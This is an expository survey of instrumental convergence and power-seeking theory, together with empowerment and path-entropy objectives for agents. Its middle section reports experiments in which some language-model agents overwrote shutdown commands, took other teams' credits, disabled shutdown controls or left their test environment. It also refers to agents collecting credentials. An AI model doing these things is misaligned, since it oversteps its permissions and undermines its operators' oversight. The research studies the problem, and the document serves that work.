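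The difficulty affects any measure that counts states. Whether a closet contains one state or 100 depends on how finely the designer describes it, and a finer description can raise the score without any change in the world. One remedy is to stop treating the rewards as independent. If all 100 states in the sealed room always had the same random reward, the room's POWER would fall back to 1/2. Defenders could then argue that the outside world contains many more outcomes that matter to an agent than either shutdown or Dreamland does. This is sensible, but it requires judging which differences matter, and the counting argument was appealing because it seemed to avoid that judgement. An agent rewarded for keeping its options open would have the same problem.

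Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even if most permutations of those numbers would make it do something else. The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them, but Thorstad sees no reason to believe that.

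He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the outcomes at 1 and −100, and swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If blackmail and murder were also options, most permutations of the values would favour some crime, but he would hardly be any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign values to outcomes at random. An agent's training doesn't assign them at random either.

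This objection seems the hardest to answer from the theorem alone, since any answer needs evidence about how training shapes goals. Krakovna and Kramár try to answer it by considering only goals that fit the training rewards. The key-collecting agent described earlier also shows that training can produce a goal no designer intended, but that goal was closely related to the agent's task, not a random permutation of all possible values.

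### Random desires and absolute power

Gallow takes a different approach from the permutation argument to studying an agent whose goals are unknown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices a perfectly rational Sia would be more likely than chance to make.

Gallow first argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, if an agent called Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, inventing new technology first would just delay the delivery. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour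 each act, so the useful question is whether an agent is likelier to choose one than the other.

Gallow finds that Sia will be biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and give her more choices later. The noise room illustrates the first bias. It averages good and bad rewards, so its result is usually middling and seldom the best available. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and he doesn't equate having more choices with having power. More options take more effort to choose between, and other people may resent an agent that has many more than they do.

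Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, whereas dangerous behaviour would involve a series of them. They add that his short discussion of such series doesn't contradict the convergence thesis. One of the biases he does find is also in dispute, as Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

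Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He uses decision trees with at least three possible outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. His setup is more general than the POWER theorem's because the agent's goal doesn't have to be a sum of rewards over time. He assigns the utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or excluding any pattern of utilities. He concludes that power, suitably defined, is useful for most goals.

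But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. In many situations neither option offers more power, so knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict their choice. The closet and the noise room suggest why ranking options is hard. They have equal POWER, but the closet is much more often the better choice, so two reasonable measures rank them differently.

Tarsney expects the convergence thesis to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If an option lets an agent bring about any outcome it likes and has no downside, no other option can be better, whatever the agent's goal. So the thesis is most predictive in a situation that today's agents rarely face and that researchers can't safely create.

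The other dispute is about how much power an agent would want. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines what it means for an act to "promote" a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his argument, seeking extreme power generally doesn't promote a goal any better than seeking a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree when the goal is open-ended. Someone who wants to have fun tonight has little use for a planet's worth of resources, but an agent that wants to maximise pleasure could use them all. They add that disempowering humanity might take a vastly superior system very little effort.

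Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming the costs are low means assuming something about its desires, which were supposed to be unknown. An agent that cares even slightly about people may count their disempowerment as a large cost. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that countries seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, since they may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

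Resisting shutdown also falls well short of catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the convergence argument needs substantial further assumptions to get from one to the other. Its proponents would have to identify situations in which the agent's way of avoiding shutdown led to an existential catastrophe, since an agent could also hide a copy of itself or persuade its operator to wait.

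### Tests on language-model agents

None of these arguments establishes how existing systems behave. Many experiments use resistance to shutdown as a sign of power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were solving a series of maths problems and were told partway through to shut themselves down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes after being explicitly told not to interfere.

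Ambiguous instructions, rather than an instinct for survival, could explain much of this behaviour, according to a follow-up analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda described in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). If a model is told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Models may also act out a story when a test resembles fiction, or behave differently because they suspect they are being tested.

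Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their own experiment to reduce these problems. They gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving a training run's results before a cost limit ended the run. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or disabling the shutdown controls. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the models had to find it in the files and tools. The researchers checked the computer's final state to see what each model had done instead of relying on the model's own account.

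Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. In two of the eight versions the rules allowed the shortcut, and the reported rates imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from those versions. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

The comparisons between versions are more informative than the overall rate:

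| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure can't succeed | +15.7 |
| Rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Rules are vague | +4.8 |
| Task is described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Allowed shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Models took shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were useful, and almost never when they weren't, even with permission. This supports the view that usefulness for the task is part of the cause. The transcripts mostly fit this too. In 74 of the 83 cases where the transcript supported reading the shortcut as task-related, the model had tried the official procedure first. When that procedure failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

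Simple safeguards also reduced shortcuts. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A policy reminder, a clear limit in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the procedure was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but an agent with a fixed drive for resources should have been harder to deter.

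Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that these results don't confirm the convergence thesis. To confirm it, researchers would need to give agents many different final goals and find that they sought the same means. Here each agent had one assigned task at a time, and some of the shortcuts are not standard examples of power-seeking. Models clearly mentioned a possible test in the transcripts of only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but a model could suspect one without writing it down.

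In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource gathering, changes to the environment and concealment. After using human labels to correct for errors in their automated scoring, they estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time they explicitly told models to seek power, so the low rates are unlikely to come from missing obvious cases, although an agent that was hiding its aims might be harder to catch. They found that exploiting badly specified tasks and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems than power-seeking.

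The rates in the two studies are similar partly by coincidence, since the researchers counted different things. In both studies, though, these models rarely gathered resources or resisted shutdown unless prompted to. Both tests used artificial environments, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that theirs left out long-running memory, cooperation between agents and irreversible effects, among other things.

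The agents in the Hugging Face attack did cooperate, and the unsolved tasks that preoccupied them were much like the versions here in which the official procedure couldn't succeed. The attack was unusual in several ways, but the agents joined it readily, which suggests that an average of 5% on short solo tasks may poorly predict what agents do when they work together on a task they can't finish honestly.

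## Can an agent's retained options be measured and used as its goal?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered access because it might help them pass a test. A designer could instead make the ability to act a goal in itself, so that an agent with no task or a mistaken one would still have a reason to avoid dead ends. *Empowerment* measures that ability as the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks situations where it could bring about many different results and tell them apart.

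### A standard that needs no task

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) starts from the practical complaint that designers have to write a new reward for each system and each task. Yet many of the things that animals and people pursue give them a wider choice of what to do next. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a good Othello player tries to keep many legal moves available. A rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't yet know what to do is to seek "higher status, more power, money and control".

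Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, add that such a standard should be universal, meaning that the same formula applies to any body in any environment, and local, meaning that it depends only on what could happen within a limited number of steps. A local standard gives the agent quick feedback, which matters because an animal can't learn from an action that kills it. The paper offers empowerment as a guide for situations where an organism has no more specific drive, with particular tasks added to it. Making empowerment an agent's only goal is a stronger proposal, and several of the objections below apply mainly to that version.

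### Control and variety

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and "receives" whatever it observes n steps later. If every sequence leads to the same observation, the channel carries nothing. The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry, and the n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this one:

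Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ).

Here I is mutual information, A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the observation after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. Because of the maximum, empowerment describes what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it usually does there.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains the measure by splitting mutual information into two parts. The first is the entropy of the next state, or how varied it is. From this one subtracts the entropy that remains once the action is known. In the four-door example, the one-step values in bits are:

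| Room | Variety of the next state | Uncertainty left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Workshop | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise room | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The noise room has zero empowerment even though it is as varied as the workshop. Unreliable controls give intermediate values. If the controls in the corridor sent the agent to the wrong state one time in ten, the corridor's empowerment would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

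The hall has a one-step empowerment of 2 bits because its four doors lead to four different states. Over two steps, the agent can also choose among the states inside a room. It can end up in the closet, either corridor state, any of the four workshop states, or somewhere in the noise room. It can therefore choose between eight outcomes, which gives 3 bits. Since it has to pick a door, an agent that maximises empowerment will enter the workshop, which also has the highest POWER.

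### Boxes, mazes and pendulums

In their first experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid where it could step in four directions or stand still. The agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, and its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number. With five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands.

Adding a fixed box lowered empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, equivalent to about 221 distinguishable outcomes, because the agent could choose both its own final position and the box's. An agent following the same formula in both cases would tend to keep away from the fixed box and approach the movable one.

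In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, equivalent to about 23 to 85 reachable cells. It tended to be highest in cells close to the rest of the maze. These results map the measure and don't record an agent's behaviour. But Klyubin and colleagues also point out that if a predator ate the agent, its empowerment would fall to zero, because all actions have the same effect after death. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid an absorbing state such as death, even without a specified penalty for dying.

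The 2008 paper moves on to balancing a pole on a cart, a standard test for control methods. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, cites later studies in which maximising empowerment alone kept a pendulum, a bicycle or a marine vehicle upright, just as a natural reward for the task would. This may be because an upright pendulum can fall either way after a small push, whereas a hanging one takes much more effort to move anywhere. These tasks suit the measure because the most empowered state happens to be the one people want. Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that this won't be true in general.

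### Does empowerment help with goals not yet known?

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proved a limited version of the claim. It distinguishes *potential empowerment*, the control an agent could have from a state, from *effective empowerment*, the control its actual policies achieve. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down. If the hiker takes different trails on different days, effective empowerment is high too.

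Their first theorem is that potential empowerment measures how far apart an agent's possible futures can be from a given state, so the most empowered states are central ones. These states need not be at the physical centre. In one of their grid worlds, an agent started in a hallway where it could pick up a key to some closed areas. Under the policy that maximised empowerment, the agent picked up the key first, then went to the middle of the room.

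The second theorem is about unknown goals. Suppose the world has finitely many states, and the agent has learned a set of *skills*, which are policies it can choose between. Somebody then draws a random reward for each state, independently and without favouring any of them, and the agent picks its best skill. Its average reward will be at least about half of the information its skills carry, where 1 bit counts as 0.69. If a patient agent treats the corridor as its whole world, the theorem guarantees about 0.34, and the agent actually gets 0.80. For the workshop, the guarantee is 0.69 and the actual figure 2.06. (Rewards in the theorem vary more widely when there are more states, so these figures aren't comparable with POWER.)

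More empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum but doesn't always raise the reward. Suppose one state lets an agent reach either of two final states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Another lets it aim at any of three, but it hits the target only 80% of the time and lands on each of the others 10% of the time, so its empowerment is only 0.66 bits. If the final states have independent rewards, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that aims for the highest reward gets 0.667 on average from the first state and 0.675 from the second. Ji and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent that maximised empowerment would choose the state that prepares it less well.

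The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds. An agent that could place a coin on any of a million points within a millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment, but its choice of point would make no difference for almost any purpose. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. The guarantee also depends on goals being spread evenly over all possible states, and real goals rarely are. If the rewards that matter depend on things the agent can't control, high empowerment doesn't help. This seems to seriously limit the claim that empowerment prepares an agent for whatever it will want.

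### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

With five actions and ten steps, an agent has almost 10 million possible action sequences, though on the open grid they lead to only 221 different cells. The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, usually starts by giving every sequence the same probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards sequences with distinctive results. It requires the probability of each result after each sequence, and an agent looking for empowered states needs this calculation for every state it might visit.

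*Variational* methods replace the exact value with a lower bound that a neural network can learn. In the version Belikov describes, the network sees the states before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The agent's reward is

log q(action | before, after) − log π(action | before),

where q is the probability the network gives to the correct action and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent chooses evenly among four actions in the workshop, a well-trained network identifies each one with certainty, and the reward is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits. In the noise room, the network can do no better than give each action a probability of ¼, so the average reward is zero. A badly trained network makes the average reward lower than the true value, never higher.

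Adding up one-step rewards can still miss control that takes several actions. Belikov gives an example that amounts to an agent making two presses, choosing between two buttons each time, and a lamp that then lights only if the presses differ. If the agent chooses at random, neither press alone carries any information about the lamp, but the two together carry 1 bit.

The original definition also requires the agent to fix all n actions in advance. A driver who had to plan every movement of the steering wheel before setting off would have very little control over the car. Recent methods therefore measure control through skills, which are policies that respond to what happens along the way. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) gives a proof that the best set of skills for this purpose contains only policies that never act at random, because randomness makes the results of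 different skills harder to tell apart.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, built a method of this kind with two policies. The first policy carries out skills, each labelled with a random code, and a classifier predicts the code from the states the skill leads to. The policy earns reward when the prediction is correct, so the skills come to have recognisably different results. The second policy earns reward for reaching states from which the choice of skill would carry a lot of information about the resulting state. Each episode starts with the second policy and then switches to a randomly chosen skill.

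| Environment | What the agent had to control | What the second policy did | What the skills then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a simulated walking robot in a closed arena | All 42 features, including the robot's joints and a ball | Walked to the middle | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer, the same arena | Only the ball's position | Walked to the ball | Kicked it in different directions |
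| BuilderBench, a gripper with three blocks | The blocks' positions | Moved behind the blocks and stayed there | Knocked them in different directions |
| Crafter, a survival game with tools and enemies | The contents of the inventory | Gathered materials and made tools | Built, mined and made more tools |

In Crafter, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after about a billion steps of training. The best earlier result Ji and colleagues found without an external reward was about 5.5. Agents also learned to avoid or kill enemies, and early in training one built a shelter from plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

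The comparison with earlier methods is less clear than it looks. The full training runs lasted two billion steps, not counting another 0.9 simulated steps that the method used for each of these. The policy that seeks empowerment controls only the first 100 steps of an episode. A skill controls the next 900, and the achievement count includes both parts. When Ji and colleagues changed the skills' reward so that it no longer estimated empowerment, the agent reached more than nine achievements. Some of the success may therefore come from learning varied skills, whether or not the agent seeks empowered states. In the other three environments, the researchers had to reimplement the two older methods they compared with theirs, because neither had complete public code.

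### The empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the effective empowerment of agents that act through text. The paper uses the measure to evaluate agents and does not train any agent to increase it. Counting states doesn't work well for text, because many different sentences can describe the same situation. The method instead turns each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Neural networks then learn to match an observation with what came later, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The estimate of empowerment is how much knowing the action improves the matching.

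The estimates closely followed exact values in two text games (a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle). Empowerment also tended to rise and fall with the agents' success. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the model to reason before acting, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Newer models have since overtaken all four. On three of the four sites, empowerment and average reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on finding the right page. When the researchers pooled all the WebArena results, the correlation was only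 0.39, still higher than the correlations for measures of variety, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

The estimator sometimes gave high scores to agents that performed badly. Qwen had high empowerment on the simulated Reddit site but did poorly because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it had plenty of control that didn't help with the task. In a test of customer service for a shop, small models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. The estimator counted these as distinguishable results, so the weaker models had higher empowerment scores.

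Song and colleagues also changed one website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) They suggest using the measure to monitor agents for unexpected gains in access, which could help people notice an agent that had started collecting credentials, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. But an agent given the measure as its goal would have a reason to collect credentials even when its task didn't require any. It would seek access as an end, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek it as a means to other goals.

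### The choice of sensors and horizon

Klyubin and colleagues showed how much empowerment depends on what the agent can observe. When they removed the pushable box's position from the agent's observations, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there. By the same reasoning, a household robot that can't tell whether a vase is intact loses no empowerment by breaking it.

The designer therefore has to decide which observations count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, that choice determined whether a robot stood in the middle of an arena or went to the ball. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted the inventory but left out health and hunger, because control over the exact level of health would include the ability to lower it. These choices are sensible, but they bring back some of the judgement that a task-free standard was supposed to avoid, since the agent's behaviour depends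 on variables someone chose for that particular setting, even if the formula is universal.

One answer is to let the agent learn which features of the world matter, which could replace a handwritten list. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* uses empowerment to learn an internal representation of the world, and Ji and colleagues cite a proposal by Dai and colleagues to apply the idea to models that an agent builds as it learns. But the features an agent can control are not always the ones that matter. An outdoor robot can't control the weather, but if its representation left the weather out for that reason, the robot would have trouble staying dry.

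The horizon, n, can also be too short or too long. A robot on a slowly leaking boat has as many options for the next minute as one on a sound boat, so with a short horizon it has no reason to fix the leak. A longer horizon makes the calculation harder and can make the measure less useful. In the 10 by 10 maze, once n is large enough to cross the whole maze, every cell has the same empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

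A very long horizon may be acceptable if the aim is only to avoid dead ends. When the agent can undo every move, such a horizon gives all states the same score, and scores differ only when some choice permanently cuts off possible outcomes. But potential empowerment can't detect a loop. The robot that keeps turning in front of an open door scores high because it could go through at any time. Its effective empowerment would be low, since that measures the control the robot's own policy achieves.

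### Getting stuck on a controllable toy

An agent that maximises empowerment is not drawn to random noise, but Belikov points out that it may become fixated on something it can control, such as a switch with many settings that gives immediate, predictable results. If the four-door example had a fifth room containing a dial with 1,000 settings, the agent would have about 10 bits of empowerment there, compared with 2 in the workshop. It would enter and stay, even if the dial were connected to nothing. Thorstad's Dreamland objection to POWER therefore applies to empowerment too.

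*Scaling Empowered Agents* reports a similar problem with one version of its method. When the objective counted control over all of the Ant agent's features, the skills and classifier overfitted to tiny changes that carried a lot of information but produced no meaningful behaviour. Adding noise to the classifier's inputs reduced the problem, because differences smaller than the noise no longer counted. The designer must decide how large a difference has to be to count, which again requires some idea of what the agent is for.

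Other agents can serve as toys too. Belikov describes two agents that take turns sending messages, each replying predictably to a given message. With eight possible messages, each agent gets 3 bits of empowerment from the exchange, even if the messages mean nothing. Other agents can also interrupt an agent's play by competing for the same toy, but they may equally well divide the toys and leave each other alone.

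Belikov doubts that changes to the agent can solve the problem, so he proposes limiting its energy instead. Each action would use some energy, and when it ran too low, the agent's movements would become unreliable or some actions would stop working. Its empowerment would then fall, giving it a reason to leave the toy and recharge. He suggests this as an experiment for others and reports no results. The limit should stop the agent from playing until it breaks down, if it looks far enough ahead. But a fully charged agent could go straight back to the dial, so the proposal addresses survival better than the choice of toy.

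### Options the agent never uses

In BuilderBench, the empowerment-seeking policy moves the gripper to a position behind the blocks and then has nothing further to do. The blocks move only because the experiment switches control to a skill after a fixed number of steps. Ji and colleagues describe the first policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it, so an agent with only the first policy would never use the empowerment it gathered.

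A small change to the four-door example shows the same thing. Suppose the agent may also wait in the hall. It can now reach five different states in one step, so the hall's empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. No room offers more than 2 bits, so the agent will wait forever. In the economists' model of option value, waiting is worthwhile only if the agent learns something while it waits. Empowerment includes no term for learning, and the hall's score stays the same even if the agent will never have a reason to choose a door.

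Catenacci Volpi and Polani deal with this by combining empowerment with a task. Their *goal-directed empowerment* is the most information the agent's actions can carry when the agent must also achieve a minimum expected value on the task:

maximise I(A; S′), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ Q̄.

Here A is a sequence of actions from state s, S′ is the state it leads to, Q is the expected task reward from taking that sequence and then acting as well as possible, and Q̄ is the minimum the designer will accept. Suppose an agent in the workshop takes one action, and its task reward is 1 for reaching a particular one of the four states and 0 for reaching any of the others.

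| Required average task value | Most empowerment the agent can keep, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that must always succeed has only one acceptable action, so its actions carry no information. If two of the states were equally good, it could keep 1 bit of empowerment without losing any task value. This fits the original slogan of "all else being equal", since empowerment doesn't reduce task value when it only decides between equally good ways of doing the task.

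In other cases, reward and empowerment conflict. Catenacci Volpi and Polani write that committing to a goal may reduce empowerment, and that staying empowered usually means losing some reward. They argue that the loss can be worthwhile when goals change often and unexpectedly, because the agent is then in a better position to pursue the next one. They developed the method for small grid worlds in which the agent already knows how its actions work. They also cite work by Leibfried and colleagues, in which combining reward and empowerment in a similar way improved simulated robots' performance early in training. That is evidence that empowerment can help an agent learn a task, but it doesn't show whether the robots would have coped better with a new one.

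A minimum task value would also have helped the agent in the earlier example, where a designer set the reward at 1 per step in the corridor and 0.9 in the workshop, then discovered that the corridor was worthless. An agent that maximised empowerment while keeping at least 90% of the best available reward would have chosen the workshop, giving up 0.1 per step, and could have carried on after the correction. The minimum would have ruled out waiting in the hall, which earned nothing. But the agent still depends on the designer's original figures. If the workshop's reward had been 0.8, the same agent would have entered the corridor, and the correction would have come too late.

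## Does rewarding varied futures keep an agent out of dead ends?

An agent that maximises empowerment can collect options and never use them. Another approach is to reward *path entropy*, which measures how varied the agent's future sequences of actions and states are. An agent that is equally likely to follow any of 16 paths has a path entropy of 4 bits, and one that can follow only a single path has a path entropy of 0. Dead ends usually leave few paths open, so an agent that seeks varied futures should have a reason to avoid them, whatever its task.

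### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules can crumple in many more ways than they can lie straight. Physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that depends on the future:

F = T ∇S(X, τ).

Here S is the entropy of the paths a system could follow from its present state X during a time τ, ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. In effect, a simulation tries many random pushes and follows the futures that result from each one. It then moves the system in the average direction of the pushes, giving more weight to those that lead to more varied paths.

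Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four simple systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart swung up a hanging pole and kept it upright, for much the same reason as an agent that maximises empowerment would. In the third, a disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc inside, which freed a third disc that the first could then push around. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled an object within reach by pushing down together on two handles joined by a string. Psychologists use similar puzzles to test tool use and cooperation in chimpanzees and crows.

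Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that such forces might provide a general, "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. But ordinary mechanics does not push a cart towards states with more varied futures. Their program calculated the futures and added the push. They suggest that a real agent could do the same with a learned model of its world, but this would make it a planner, which is much more than a simple physical process.

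Inside Science quoted Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute, who called the paper "provocative" and "not science as usual". Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, had objected to a critical New Yorker article by Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis, but then decided he might have been too hasty. He still found the paper interesting and soberly presented. He concluded that the critics were mainly targeting claims Wissner-Gross had made about the work elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up.

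Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a problem in the mathematics. Someone who flips a coin ten times produces 10 bits of entropy whether they stand in the corner of a room or in the middle. Similarly, if random noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount of path entropy everywhere. S is then the same wherever the system starts, so the force is zero. Kappen points out that all four examples have noise of this kind.

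Kappen argues that the walls don't change this, because the particle bounces off them, and each bouncing path is a mirror image of one that carries straight on. Walls that absorbed the particle could produce a force, but then the behaviour would come entirely from the walls. He allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. He accepts that the simulated objects moved as described, but objects that the published theory can't explain why.

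### The maximum occupancy principle

Path entropy can guide an agent only if some states allow more variety than others. The *maximum occupancy principle* meets this condition by counting the agent's own choices, since more actions are available in some states than in others. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to occupy as much of the space of possible actions and states as they can. Under this principle, food and other rewards matter only because they let the agent keep moving.

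The value of a state s is the average of

Σ γᵗ [α H(action | state) + β H(next state | state, action)],

where the sum runs over all future steps t, H is entropy, and γ is the discount factor. The first term measures how varied the agent's choices are. The second measures how unpredictable the result is once the agent has chosen. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive this formula from a few conditions. An agent should gain more by taking an unlikely path than a likely one, the gain should vary smoothly with the path's probability p, and the average gain over two steps should be the sum of the average gains for each step. They prove that the gain must then be proportional to −ln p. The average of −ln p is entropy, measured here in *nats* because the logarithm is natural (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

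The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. Under the best policy,

V(s) = α ln Σ exp{[β H(next state | s, a) + γ E V(next state)] / α},

where the sum is over the available actions a and E is the average over possible next states. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum, so an action with a better future is more likely, but no available action ever has zero probability. The paper proves that these equations have exactly one solution and that an agent can find it by starting from any guess and applying them repeatedly.

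An absorbing state such as death has one action, "stay", with one result, so its entropy is zero at every step and its value is zero. No state can have a negative value when the number of actions is finite and β is zero or more. Death therefore has the lowest possible value, even though the formula contains no reward for survival.

### Noise in the four-door example

An agent in the workshop can choose evenly among four actions, which gives it ln 4, or 1.386 nats, per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 1.386/(1 − 0.9) = 13.86. The table gives the values of all four rooms with α = 1.

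| Room | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Workshop | 13.86 | 13.86 | 13.86 |
| Noise room | 13.86 | 27.73 | 0 |

When β is 0, the noise room is worth as much as the workshop because it also has four actions, even though they all have the same effect. An agent in the hall enters each of these two rooms just under half the time, the corridor about once in a thousand tries, and the closet about twice in a million. If the agent may also wait in the hall, it waits on only 26% of its turns and soon leaves, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment would stay there forever.

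Any positive weight β on state entropy makes the noise room the best choice. The agent enters it 78% of the time when β is 0.1 and almost always when β is 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β, which penalises unpredictable results, approximates empowerment. In this example, a β of −1 ranks the rooms the same way empowerment does, but the agent is then no longer seeking varied states.

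Danger can counteract the attraction to noise. Suppose each step in the noise room has five equally likely results, one of which is falling into the closet permanently. With β at 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the noise room is worth 10.70, less than the workshop. With a discount factor of 0.5, the noise room is worth 4.99 and the workshop 2.77, so a short-sighted agent still enters the noise room.

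### Food, predators and a swinging pole

The same pattern appeared in a grid world of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. When moves in one room had random results, agents spent more time there as β increased. They spent less time there as γ increased, because a far-sighted agent took into account that it couldn't reliably reach food from that room.

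The basic version had no noise, and β was 0. The researchers compared the occupancy agent with a random walker and with an agent that received a reward for each step it survived and a tiny bonus for food. They made the rewarded agent act at random on 45% of its steps, the highest rate at which it could survive as long as the occupancy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before seeing much of the grid. The occupancy agent visited every part of the grid unless food supplied very little energy. When its energy ran low, it headed straight for food with almost no variation.

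In a second grid world, a "cat" tended to move towards a "mouse". The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter, but it had to leave home to eat. An occupancy-maximising mouse often approached the cat, led it around an obstacle and reached the food while the cat was on the other side. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for survival did the same, but 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The experiment doesn't show that the first mouse's extra variety was useful, because the cat couldn't learn. A predictable route might be dangerous if it could.

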